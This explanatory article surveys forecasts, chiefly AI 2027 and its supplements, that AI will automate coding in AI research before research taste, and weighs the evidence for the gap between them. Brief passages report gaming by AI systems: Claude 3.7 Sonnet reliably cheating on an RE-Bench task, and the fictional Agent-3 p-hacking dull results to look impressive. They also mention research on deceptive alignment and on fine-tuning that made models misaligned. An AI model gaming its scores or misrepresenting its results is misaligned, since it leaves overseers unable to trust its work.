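# Forecasts that place automated coding before automated research taste

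## Coding, research taste and the time between their automation

Staff at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind think up better ways to train AI systems, write code to test them, run experiments and build whatever works into the next model. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, above all the coding. Since 2023, several forecasters have predicted that AI will match the best engineers at writing and running experiments some time before it matches the best scientists at deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. Researchers call this second skill research taste.

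The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after he left OpenAI in 2024, and his recruits included Eli Lifland, who ranks first in a forecasting programme at the research organisation RAND. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a fictional American company in early 2027. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, follows within about a year.

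### One cycle of AI research

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the supplement to AI 2027 on what happens after AI masters coding, divides AI software research into experiment selection and experiment implementation. Selection means thinking up experiments, ranking them and interpreting their results. Implementation means coding, running and monitoring them. Suppose a team wants its models to learn as much as before from less data. Deciding which training methods to test and interpreting the results would be selection, while coding the tests, running them and monitoring them would be implementation.

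| Step | What the team does | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A researcher suspects that models learn more if they meet the hardest examples late in training | Selection |
| Choice of experiment | The team has computing power for one of four candidate tests this week; it decides to train two small models on the same data in different orders | Selection |
| Code | An engineer writes the program that reorders the data and trains both models | Implementation |
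| Run | The models train for two days while someone watches for crashes and bugs | Implementation |
| Interpretation | One model scores slightly higher; the team asks whether the gain is noise, and whether it would survive in a far larger model | Selection |
| Next choice | The team repeats the test, scales it up or drops the idea | Selection |

A real company runs many such cycles at once. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch, most of the company's computing power goes into one big training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does one small training run a week and debugs its code with even smaller warm-up runs. The ideas that survive move up to larger tests, and a few end up in the big run. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiment.

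The split between coding and research taste is rough. Researchers interviewed for Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) described work that fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communication, and studying other people's work. The last two belong to neither category. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks, each with a rating from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). It divides tasks that call for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, more finely because people disagree about them.

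Even monitoring is hard to classify as either coding or research taste. It counts as implementation, but stopping a run early because the answer is already clear requires judging what the answer is. Kokotajlo and Lifland list early stopping both among the gains from an AI that only codes and among the gains from an AI with the full range of research skills.

### Research taste

Two hypothetical researchers at the same company each have enough compute for ten small experiments a month. They use the same AI coding tool, so they write code equally fast and with equally few bugs. One spends most of her runs on variations of a method that already works, where almost any result would leave her plans unchanged. The other runs an experiment only if the outcome could change what he does next. By the end of the month, she has found one improvement that holds up in a large model and he has found five.

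The difference is taste, and the forecasters measure it in just this way. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland explains that a researcher with five times better taste gets five times more value from each unit of experiment compute. What he calls research effort combines the number of experiments a project can run with the quality of their selection:

research effort = experiment throughput × research taste

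Doubling either experiment throughput or research taste doubles research effort. But faster coding raises throughput only until the chips are in constant use, while better taste makes each experiment on those chips more useful. Lifland acknowledges that taste also has a ceiling, but he expects the shortage of compute for experiments to limit the gains from coding sooner.

It is uncertain how much people differ in research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with a factor of 3.25 from experiment selection alone. This is weak evidence because the sample was small, the respondents were friends of the people asking, and they were guessing about a hypothetical. The researchers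 interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* disagreed about the related question of how much a company would gain if abundant AI labour made every experiment as informative and efficient as the best ones are now, and some expected only a small effect.

### Milestones and measures

The AI Futures Project marks the automation of each skill with a milestone. The superhuman coder (SC) of *AI 2027* does the coding in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer, and 5 per cent of the company's compute is enough to run 30 times as many copies as there are human researchers. The project's December 2025 revision, the *AI Futures Model*, uses a weaker milestone instead, the automated coder (AC), which is an AI that can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. By August 2026 the project was describing the AC as the point where the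 company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) matches the best human AI researcher, including in research taste. In the April 2025 version, it must also be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous, like the SC. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work.

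The gap, in what follows, is the calendar time between the coding milestone (SC or AC) and SAR. The AI 2027 authors calculate it from two other quantities. Human-only time is how long the company's researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next if they had a fixed stock of chips and could not use the new AI in their work. The research speed-up is how many times faster AI software progress runs with AI help than without it: if one week with AI achieves what would otherwise take five, the speed-up is 5. Lifland gave AXRP a worked example with figures he was recalling from memory. If humans alone would need three years to get from SC to SAR, and the SC makes research five times faster, the gap is

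3 years ÷ 5 = 0.6 years,

or a little over seven months. The published forecast is less simple, because the speed-up keeps rising as the AI improves on the way to SAR.

Coding uplift measures only how many times faster engineers complete coding work with AI help, and it can be far larger than the research speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an SC would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, since the team would still have to wait for experiments to finish and then discuss what to do next.

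Something like this difference has appeared at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on how much AI was accelerating research there. Staff with access to the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Neither number exactly matches the quantities above, because staff rated all their work, not only coding, and the benchmark figure compares Anthropic with its own past, not with an Anthropic that has no AI. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment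 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Effective compute, a term used mainly in forecasts of when coding will be automated, is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A method that halves the computation needed for a given result therefore doubles the effective compute of the same chips. Lifland prefers to plot AI progress against effective compute rather than time, because spending on chips and hiring of researchers cannot keep growing at their present pace.

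The other term, time horizon, comes from METR. It is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a ten-hour horizon at 50 per cent succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. METR's tasks lean heavily towards software, and Epoch AI points out that they leave out much of research, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success. A long time horizon is therefore better evidence of coding ability than of research taste.

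### Empirical and conceptual alignment work

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems too capable for people to check directly. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts this research by how people can tell good work from bad.

In empirical alignment work, researchers settle questions by running experiments on models. One of Carlsmith's examples is a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models on code with security holes and found that the models became notably misaligned. Another team can repeat the experiment, change the code and see whether the effect remains. This work goes through the same cycle as the data-ordering example, from idea to code to interpretation, and benefits from taste for the same reasons.

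Conceptual alignment work is about what the alignment problem is and what would count as solving it. Carlsmith cites as an example a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on learned optimisation. In learned optimisation, training might produce a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that goal might differ from the one its developers intended. Readers in 2019 could reason about the argument and dispute it, but they had little to test it on. Carlsmith thinks people have been much worse at judging this kind of work, as in philosophy or futurism, than at judging work in physics or biology.

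Carlsmith classifies research by how it is evaluated, not by the kind of thinking it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as empirical under Carlsmith's distinction because physicists could check it with mathematics and observation. Research can also become empirical as models improve. For example, researchers have begun to run experiments on deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims), which used to be a matter of argument alone.

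A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. The commenter had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found very different numbers. Carlsmith's definition still holds, because further measurements can help decide which number is right. But someone has to work out why the numbers differ and which measurement to make next. That is experiment selection, so automating the code alone would not automate empirical alignment work.

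### The claim and the evidence behind it

The claim that coding comes before research taste is partly true by definition. Coding is part of an AI researcher's work, so no AI can be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) without also being a superhuman coder (SC). If AI matched the best human taste first and mastered coding last, it would reach both milestones at the same time. The forecasters also predict that AI will still lack taste when it masters coding, mainly because code is easier to check than a choice of experiment. They were not certain of this, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15 per cent chance that the first SC would already be a SAR or very close to one.

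The claim also covers how long the gap between the two lasts. In the AI 2027 story it is five months, from March to August 2027. A gap of a few months would leave little time for research that has to wait for human decisions, while several years would be enough for whole research programmes.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that, after coding is automated but before research taste is, elite human scientists will manage large teams of AI agents that carry out their research ideas very quickly. How this period affects alignment researchers depends largely on which ideas the agents can usefully carry out and how much of the remaining work is conceptual.

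The forecasters say that much of the input to these forecasts is judgment. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer to *Takeoff Forecast* saying that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The AI Futures Project similarly warned that data support only some of the parameter values in its newer model and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts that model's date for the coding milestone more than its estimate of the speed of progress afterward, which includes the gap between automated coding and automated research taste. Lifland told AXRP that human-only time was the weakest part of the original method because it is hard to know even how to ask people about it.

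Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have also been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. A government that slowed the companies down could therefore delay both milestones, or lengthen the gap between them, without proving the forecasters wrong.

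## 2023–2024: early forecasts of automated AI research

The terms "superhuman coder" (SC) and "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) date from 2025. Before then, Tom Davidson measured automation as a share of all tasks, and OpenAI planned for AI that would do a researcher's whole job. AI researchers who described their own work to interviewers made the clearest early statements that coding would be automated first. Some of them doubted that people could hand the coding to AI while keeping the judgment for themselves.

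### From 20 per cent of tasks to all of them

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" meant that employers would profit from rearranging their work around the AI and could do so within a year. There also had to be enough chips to run an AI in place of every person doing the task.

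The calculation divides a distance by a speed. Davidson ranked tasks by the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do them, and the distance runs from the 20 per cent mark to the 100 per cent mark. His best guess was that the first would take 10³² arithmetic operations of training using 2020 algorithms and the second 10³⁶, a difference of a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. The evidence for this figure was weak. The difference between OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggested about five orders of magnitude, while the relation between brain size and ability in people and animals suggested about two. Davidson considered anything from one to eight plausible.

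The speed is how fast the effective compute in the largest training run grows, through better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending. With human effort alone, his rough figure was half an order of magnitude a year:

4 orders of magnitude ÷ 0.5 per year = 8 years.

A more careful simulation of human effort lengthened this estimate to about 12 years. Davidson then modeled AI taking over research tasks as it became able to do them, which shortened the estimate to about 5 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland later built their forecast in the same way, but they count only software improvements and hold training compute fixed, so their estimates are not directly comparable to Davidson's.

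How much partial automation helps depends on the tasks that remain. If AI takes over half of the tasks in research, people can put all their time into the other half, and output at least doubles. It can rise further, because AI can do far more of its half than people ever did, but at some point the human half holds everything up. For an automated share x, Davidson's best guess puts the gain between

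1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³,

which is 2 to 8 times when AI does half of the tasks and 4 to 64 times when it does three quarters. If coding goes first, research taste is part of what remains. Davidson also allowed for a shortage of computing power for experiments, which could hold back software research even after AI had taken over all the thinking.

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs to reflect his uncertainty. The median time from 20 to 100 per cent was 2.9 years for the economy as a whole and 4.3 years for research on software and hardware. His best guesses, after he adjusted for what the model leaves out, were 3 and 5 years. For research he gave a 10 per cent chance of a year or less and a 10 per cent chance of 25 years or more. The research figures are longer because the count starts earlier. He explains in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* that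 he expected AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so research would reach 20 per cent sooner.

None of this gives the length of the gap between SC and SAR, because Davidson did not specify which research tasks would be automated first. His model can estimate when 30 per cent of research will be automated, but that 30 per cent could be any mixture of coding and judgment. *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of his study, lists writing code for a specified function and devising a strategy for a specified objective side by side as example tasks.

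Weighting tasks by earnings also makes research taste look minor. Suppose a salaried researcher spends one hour a week choosing experiments and thirty hours coding them. Choosing then counts for a thirtieth as much as coding, even if a bad choice wastes the whole week. By this measure, AI could automate nearly all of her job without being able to choose good experiments.

Davidson expected alignment work to be especially useful on systems that are similar to AI that could threaten human survival but are not yet that dangerous. Developers may build such systems first, and a faster takeoff would leave less time to do alignment work on them.

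Other forecasters disagreed about whether AI could speed up research without first becoming as adaptable as people. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue between Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, Cotra thought developers could train AI directly to be very good at machine-learning engineering and AI research, even if it transferred skills to new areas less well than humans do. Erdil thought there was a substantial chance that lasting deficiencies would stop AI from fully automating AI research. Cotra treated engineering and research together. On her view, one would be automated before the other only if direct training worked better for it, which is roughly what Kokotajlo later argued with Lifland.

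The 2025 milestones have replaced Davidson's percentages as a guide to the order in which AI acquires research skills. His starting point is also out of date. In 2023 he estimated from the size of the AI market that AI could readily automate less than 1 per cent of cognitive tasks.

### The automated researcher as a single goal

In July 2023 OpenAI made automated research part of its safety plan. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with four years, until mid-2027, to solve the problem of steering AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured. On AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the team would train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence.

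The plan needed an AI that could do all of a researcher's work, closer to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) for alignment than to a superhuman coder (SC). An AI that could only code would still need people to decide what to test and whether the results solved the problem, and much of that work is conceptual when the problem is aligning superintelligence.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. Sutskever and Leike left the company the same month, and Leike moved to Anthropic to continue alignment research.

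Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Companies could then run the equivalent of many millions of automated researchers and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Aschenbrenner mostly treated engineering and research as one job. But when he discussed what might slow things down, he suggested that a rough automated engineer with blind spots elsewhere might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and AI that does more than 90 per cent of a researcher's work about a year later.

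He separated engineering from the rest of research, but only in passing, and he gave no method for estimating the time between automating the two. He also expected research taste to be fairly easy to automate. Automated researchers could read every paper in the field and study every past experiment at their company, and he thought this would give them better intuitions than any human has. He mostly did not address whether reading about experiments is enough to learn how to choose them. AI 2027, published ten months later, defined milestones for the two stages and calculated the time between them.

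### Thirty copies of every colleague

In March 2024, interviewers put a thought experiment to five current or former employees of leading AI companies, and Forethought published the results a year later. In the scenario, each person at an AI company has 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast as the original, which amounts to 900 times as much thinking, while compute keeps growing at its recent rate. The interviewers asked how long it would take to make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years. They also asked how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if no experiment had bugs, or if the copies spent more time designing experiments well.

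| Interviewee | Normal progress, and the time it would take | Implied speed-up | Gain from no bugs | Gain from better design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 | 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times |
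| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3; 5 to 10 | 5% | 10 to 15% |

Forethought summarises the answers as 2 to 20 times the current pace, although the lowest answer works out at 1.5. The interviewees also disagreed about whether the speed-up would grow or shrink over time. The fourth expected a tenfold speed-up over the first three years' worth of progress but only about threefold over ten years' worth, while the first and fifth expected larger speed-ups over longer periods. One person thought the copies would use up the easy improvements and then need more compute. Another expected a paradigm shift comparable to the discovery of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) within 3 to 10 years, and thought abundant labour would speed up the exploratory work that leads to such a shift.

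Most of the five interviewees named the time that experiments take to run as the main limit. This is why 900 times the labour brought such modest gains, and why experiment design matters so much in the scenario. The first and fifth interviewees expected gains of 10 to 15 per cent from better design, while the third and fourth expected the experimental work to go at least twice as fast.

One sceptical interviewee said that choosing experiments close to optimally "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", and another argued that noise in the results limits how good anyone's choices can be. A third suggested instead that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than all the rest, so a company that picked more of those few would gain a great deal. These views imply very different sizes for the effect of automating taste, and five guesses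 are not enough to settle which is right.

Two features of the scenario also limit what it can show about the gap. The copies have the same abilities as the people they replace, so the company gets more and faster judgment, but no better judgment than its best researcher already had. Everything is also automated at once, so there is no period when AI can code but lacks taste. One interviewee objected to this, saying that real AI systems would probably be much better than humans at some things and worse at others.

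Another person came close to a two-stage forecast. Asked about AI that searches for new model designs, they expected limited value at first and more substantial speed-ups once AI matched humans at setting priorities and planning research.

The interviewers found all five people through their own professional networks, and Forethought considers the answers most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The numbers are now used mainly as one input to Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of how much an SAR would speed up research.

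### Which tasks would go first

Owen's interviews for Epoch AI, published in August 2024, covered the job task by task. The full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), describes eight interviewees: three who worked or had recently worked at large AI companies, two who worked on open-source projects, two graduate students and one person at a start-up. In the first half of an hour-long interview, they described their work and predicted how far AI would automate it over the next five years. In the second half, they considered two test tasks. One was to replace part of a language model with a variant that needs less compute, retrain the model and measure its performance. The other was to find a timing error in code that runs on graphics chips.

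All eight expected automation over those five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, and not on creating hypotheses or analysing results. Owen sorted the tasks by how easy they seemed to automate:

| Ease of automation | Tasks | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | Coding first versions of experiments, debugging, monitoring training runs | Coding assistants keep improving; fixes are easier to verify; monitoring is often repetitive |
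| Unclear | Planning experiments in detail, making systems efficient, organising large training runs | Interviewees disagreed about how formulaic the planning is; much of the know-how is missing from training data |
| Harder | Setting research directions, interpreting results | Both need deep reasoning in new situations |

Selecting experiments involves setting a research direction and turning it into a list of experiments. The first task looked hard to automate, but the second might be easier, since supervisors already delegate it to their students. AI could therefore acquire part of what forecasters call taste well before the rest.

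Six interviewees stressed that planning is vital to a project, but their descriptions suggest it takes far less time than coding and debugging. Automating coding could therefore free most of a researcher's week without improving the decisions that determine how valuable the research is.

The interviewees disagreed about pace. Two thought that within five years AI agents would run experiments from a plain-language description, which might cover half or more of their current work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The remaining two expected only a modest effect on research, and one interviewee called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent an extremely optimistic upper limit. The interviewees also disagreed about the test tasks. Six thought an AI that could do them would automate a significant part of AI research, and one put the share at 60 per cent of their own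 time. A sceptic thought the first task would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

Two interviewees questioned this division of labour. They argued that researchers need to know the details of an implementation to understand the results and form the next hypothesis. One said that when you do something for the first time, writing the code yourself and seeing every decision it involves is part of doing good research. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* also quotes a related concern, that when an agent tests an idea and reports that it failed, the researcher has to decide whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake. If these objections hold, scientists who manage teams of coding agents would gain less than the agents' speed suggests, because they would spend much of the saved time reading code. More reliable agents would reduce doubts about failed tests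 more than they would reduce the need to know the implementation.

Eight people, some recruited through existing contacts, are a small sample for a claim about the whole field. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities about automating AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). According to Field (*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, 2026), by August 2026 making AI better at programming and AI research was increasingly a top priority at the leading companies, and their coding models were improving with every release.

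## April 2025: why AI 2027 put coding first

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as it builds a series of AI systems. It describes each system's coding ability and, less consistently, its research taste. The reasons for putting coding first appear in the story, its footnotes and two technical supplements.

### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

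| Date in the story | System | Coding | Research taste | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Very fast on well-specified problems, bad at even simple long tasks | Not stated | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost as good as the top human experts | 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Superhuman coder (SC) | Weak, with no percentile | 4 |
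| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Superhuman; the best human researchers no longer code | Best humans still better in some respects | 10 |
| August to September 2027 | Agent-4 | Superhuman | Better at AI research than any human (SAR) | 25 in August, about 50 in September |

AI 2027 gives a percentile for research taste only for Agent-2, and the comparison group is strong. A system at the 25th percentile would choose experiments better than a quarter of the scientists at the world's leading AI company. AI 2027 counts both designing and coding an experiment as engineering. Its definition of taste covers what to study next, which experiments to run and hunches about new paradigms.

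The supplements disagree about how much research taste the first SC would have. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume the 25th percentile, the same as Agent-2 two months earlier. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, expect at least the 50th percentile of researchers at leading companies. To become a SAR, an SC would still have to surpass the taste of three quarters of human researchers at its company under the first estimate, and at most half under the second.

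AI 2027 has a smaller discrepancy over when the SAR arrives. Its list of milestones puts the SAR in August 2027, five months after the SC, but Agent-4 first appears in the September chapter. August fits slightly better because OpenBrain's research speed-up that month is 25x, the same as Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for a SAR.

These dates belong to one plausible story. The April 2025 text of *AI 2027*, as copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 2027 as the most likely year for the SC, while the authors' median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2030. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the story's milestones. But the team made it fairly late, when changing the story's pace would have required a lot of rewriting, and he described the forecast as mainly an explanation of their reasoning.

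### The argument for the order

The case for coding first comes down to four premises:

1. AI can learn from a great deal of existing code, while there is much less data on good and bad choices of experiment.
2. A computer can check code by running it, so a company can cheaply produce new practice problems and score the answers.
3. Researchers find out late whether a direction was worth pursuing, and even then they struggle to score it.
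4. AI improves fastest at skills with plentiful data and quick, reliable scores.

AI 2027 takes the last of these for granted. If all four hold, AI should master the implementation of experiments before their selection. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that the AI systems of early 2025 already helped more with coding than with selecting experiments.

OpenBrain buys some of the missing data by paying people to record themselves doing long tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the cost at about $4 billion a year, for 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour. That pays for 40 million hours of recorded work, enough for 5 million one-day coding tasks but only 20,000 year-long research projects, the first of which would take a year to arrive.

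A company also has records of its own past experiments, which Aschenbrenner had expected automated researchers to learn from. But these records don't show what the company would have found from experiments it decided not to run, and whether a choice was good depends partly on the alternatives.

Scarce data would matter less to an AI that could learn from a few examples, as people do. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that an AI may need this ability to work as a research scientist, though not as a research engineer, and that today's methods may not provide it. In the story, OpenBrain gets from Agent-3 to Agent-4 partly through new learning algorithms that need less data.

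Developers' priorities may also explain the observation about early 2025. AI 2027 attributes Agent-1's skill at AI research to OpenBrain's decision to prioritise the relevant skills, as well as the company's large codebases and the ease of giving automatic feedback on code. An AI whose developers concentrated on code would be better at code even if taste were just as easy to learn.

It was also unclear how good AI was at either skill in 2025. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI 2027*, a commenter who was apparently one of its authors said the scenario put AI coding in mid-2025 at the bottom of the professional range. The commenter conceded that this might be too high, since AI was probably worse than a bad professional at longer tasks, though perhaps better at short ones. A footnote to the scenario cites two papers, one on an AI "co-scientist" and one on AI-generated research ideas, as some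 evidence that AI already had a basic form of research taste.

### Scoring code and scoring experiments

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Coding and research taste differ mostly in how attempts are scored.

A team might want to know whether a model learns more when the hardest examples come late in training. It needs a program that puts the data in that order. An engineer can write 20 tests for the program, such as checks that it keeps every example and sorts them correctly. An attempt that passes 17 of the tests gets a reward of 17/20, or 0.85. The tests might take a minute to run and should give the same result each time.

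Suppose the company wants to reward a model for choosing this experiment over the team's three other candidates. To find out whether the model chose the best one, the team has to run all four. At two days each, that takes eight days on the same chips, long enough for the test suite to score more than 11,000 programs. Even then, the team would not know whether the winning idea still works in a much larger model.

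Luck makes the score even less reliable. Suppose well-chosen experiments lead to a lasting improvement 30 per cent of the time and badly chosen ones 20 per cent of the time. A single result is then almost no evidence of whether the experiment was well chosen. The company would need roughly 150 experiments of each kind before the difference was likely to be distinguishable from chance.

Automatic scoring of code also has problems. Lifland and Jurkovic based part of their forecast on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI engineering tasks with objective scores, but left out two. They excluded one because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it, and the other, an experiment on scaling laws, because models could too easily succeed by luck. A company can write better tests to stop the cheating, but it needs many more research tasks to remove the effect of luck.

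In AI 2027, OpenBrain makes up for the lack of a score by having AI judge the results. It develops Agent-3 partly through iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, OpenBrain uses far more computing power than usual on each problem. The model thinks for longer, uses tools and consults other copies, and the company keeps the best results. In the distillation step, OpenBrain trains the model to reach equally good results quickly. It then repeats both steps with the improved model.

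This method only works if something can tell good results from bad ones. According to AI 2027, early versions had worked for years on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to verify. By March 2027 in the story, the models can judge more subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, well enough for OpenBrain to use the method on many other tasks. The five-month gap depends heavily on this assumption. If AI judges stayed poor at assessing research, OpenBrain would have to rely on slow and noisy results from real experiments.

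### Training tasks for taste

In AI 2027, once OpenBrain has Agent-3, it uses the cheap coding labour to build new training tasks. In the older tasks, the model got some chips and instructions for experiments, and was scored as a machine-learning engineer. In the new ones, a thousand copies get a few hundred chips, an internet connection and a set of research challenges, and must make progress together. The instructions end with "The more impressive it is, the higher your score."

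But a result can be impressive without being true. In the next chapter, Agent-3 sometimes makes dull experiments look exciting by p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a striking result. A judge that rewarded impressive research without catching p-hacking would train bad research taste into the model.

Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest four more specific tasks for an AI that manages a team of SCs: replicate a paper, improve on the best existing result, predict an experiment's outcome before it runs, and predict recent breakthroughs using only older training data. Replicating a paper is the easiest to score, because the model can compare its numbers with the published ones, but the original researchers have already chosen the experiment. Improving on the best existing result requires choosing what to try, but it is slow to score, and the reward would not show whether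 the improvement came from good taste or good engineering.

Testing how well a model predicts results takes less compute than running new experiments, because a company could ask it thousands of questions about experiments already run. For example, if a model gives a 70 per cent chance that training on hard examples last will help, a common scoring rule gives a penalty of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it does help and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A model that predicted well could help researchers decide which experiments to skip. But good prediction is only part of taste, since a model could also score almost perfectly on experiments that were never worth running because everyone already knew how they would turn out.

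For the breakthrough task, the company would take a model whose training data ends six months ago and ask it which lines of research have succeeded since. This is closer to choosing a research direction. However, there may be only a few breakthroughs in six months, and people have to agree on which results count. Promising ideas that nobody tried would look like failures. The company also can't just add questions about earlier research, because if the training data includes the papers of 2025, it already shows what worked that year. To get more questions, the company would have to train another model on older data or wait for new research.

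Kokotajlo and Lifland write that reliable answers for such tasks seem really hard to get and that this could be "a huge conceptual blocker". But they think it would not affect every task, and that the company would by then have superhuman coders to help with the work.

### Why coding and taste might arrive together

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 per cent chance that the first SC is already a SAR, or very close to one, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things people consider difficult, such as chess, proved much easier for computers than things a small child can do, such as walking and recognising objects. Research taste could likewise be easier for machines than people expect.

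AI 2027 also describes two ways in which an AI that learns to code might develop research taste as well. The skills may be close enough that training on one improves the other. Or great engineers and great scientists may share general abilities, such as making plans and noticing when they are stuck, and differ only in what they know and understand.

Lifland said on AXRP that when the team began the scenario, Kokotajlo felt that AI was already very good at most things and mainly lacked the ability to work on long tasks. Lifland includes in this ability correcting one's own mistakes, breaking problems down and switching approaches when one isn't working, and he expects these skills to help with a wide variety of tasks. If so, training an AI on long coding projects would also teach it much of what a researcher does.

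Knowledge may be the easier part of research taste for AI to acquire. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that AI is well suited to some parts of taste, such as knowing the machine-learning literature and producing many ideas quickly and cheaply, although they judge that its weaknesses matter more. Neither strength helps much in choosing which of a hundred plausible ideas should get this week's computing time. So the case that coding and research taste will be automated at about the same time is weaker than the list of skills they share suggests, but that outcome is hard to rule out.

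Another argument for a short gap is that much good engineering is also hard to score. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of secure, clean code that does what the scientist in charge wanted. A test suite can check whether a program sorts the data correctly, but not whether the sorted data answers the scientist's question. If a company finds a way to train an SC on such work, they suggest, the same approach might produce a SAR "with a bit of extra tinkering".

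Lifland and Jurkovic include this difficulty in their SC forecast as one of seven gaps between an AI that excels on RE-Bench and an SC. To close it, an AI must learn to work without ready-made tests, from only a vague description of what a project should deliver. Lifland estimated that this would take 6 months of progress at the 2024 pace, and Jurkovic estimated 3. Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who supplied an outside view, estimated about 18 months, the largest of their seven estimates.

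If the higher estimate is right, coding will take longer to automate, and by then the company will also know more about training AI on work that is hard to score. Both effects make a short gap between coding and taste more likely. Some difference would remain, because a scientist can often tell within hours whether a program does what she meant, but may need months to learn whether a research direction was worth it. So the difficulty of checking research is a good reason to expect coding to be automated first, but a weaker reason to expect taste to take much longer.

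### What the definitions settle in advance

The definitions also rule out the SC coming after the SAR, because coding is part of AI research. The gap between them can therefore be zero but never negative. Suppose coding and taste were equally likely to come first, with the other following six months later. The gap would be six months if coding came first and zero if taste did, because the SAR would have to wait for coding. The average gap would be three months, even though neither skill was more likely to come first.

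A forecast with a positive average gap is not enough to show that coding is easier to automate than research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland's testable claim is that there is an 85 per cent chance the first superhuman coder (SC) will still fall clearly short of the best human researchers. The clearest evidence against their reasoning would be an AI that chose experiments as well as the best scientists but still needed human engineers to write the code. The milestone dates alone would not reveal this, because a gap of zero could also mean that both skills had arrived together.

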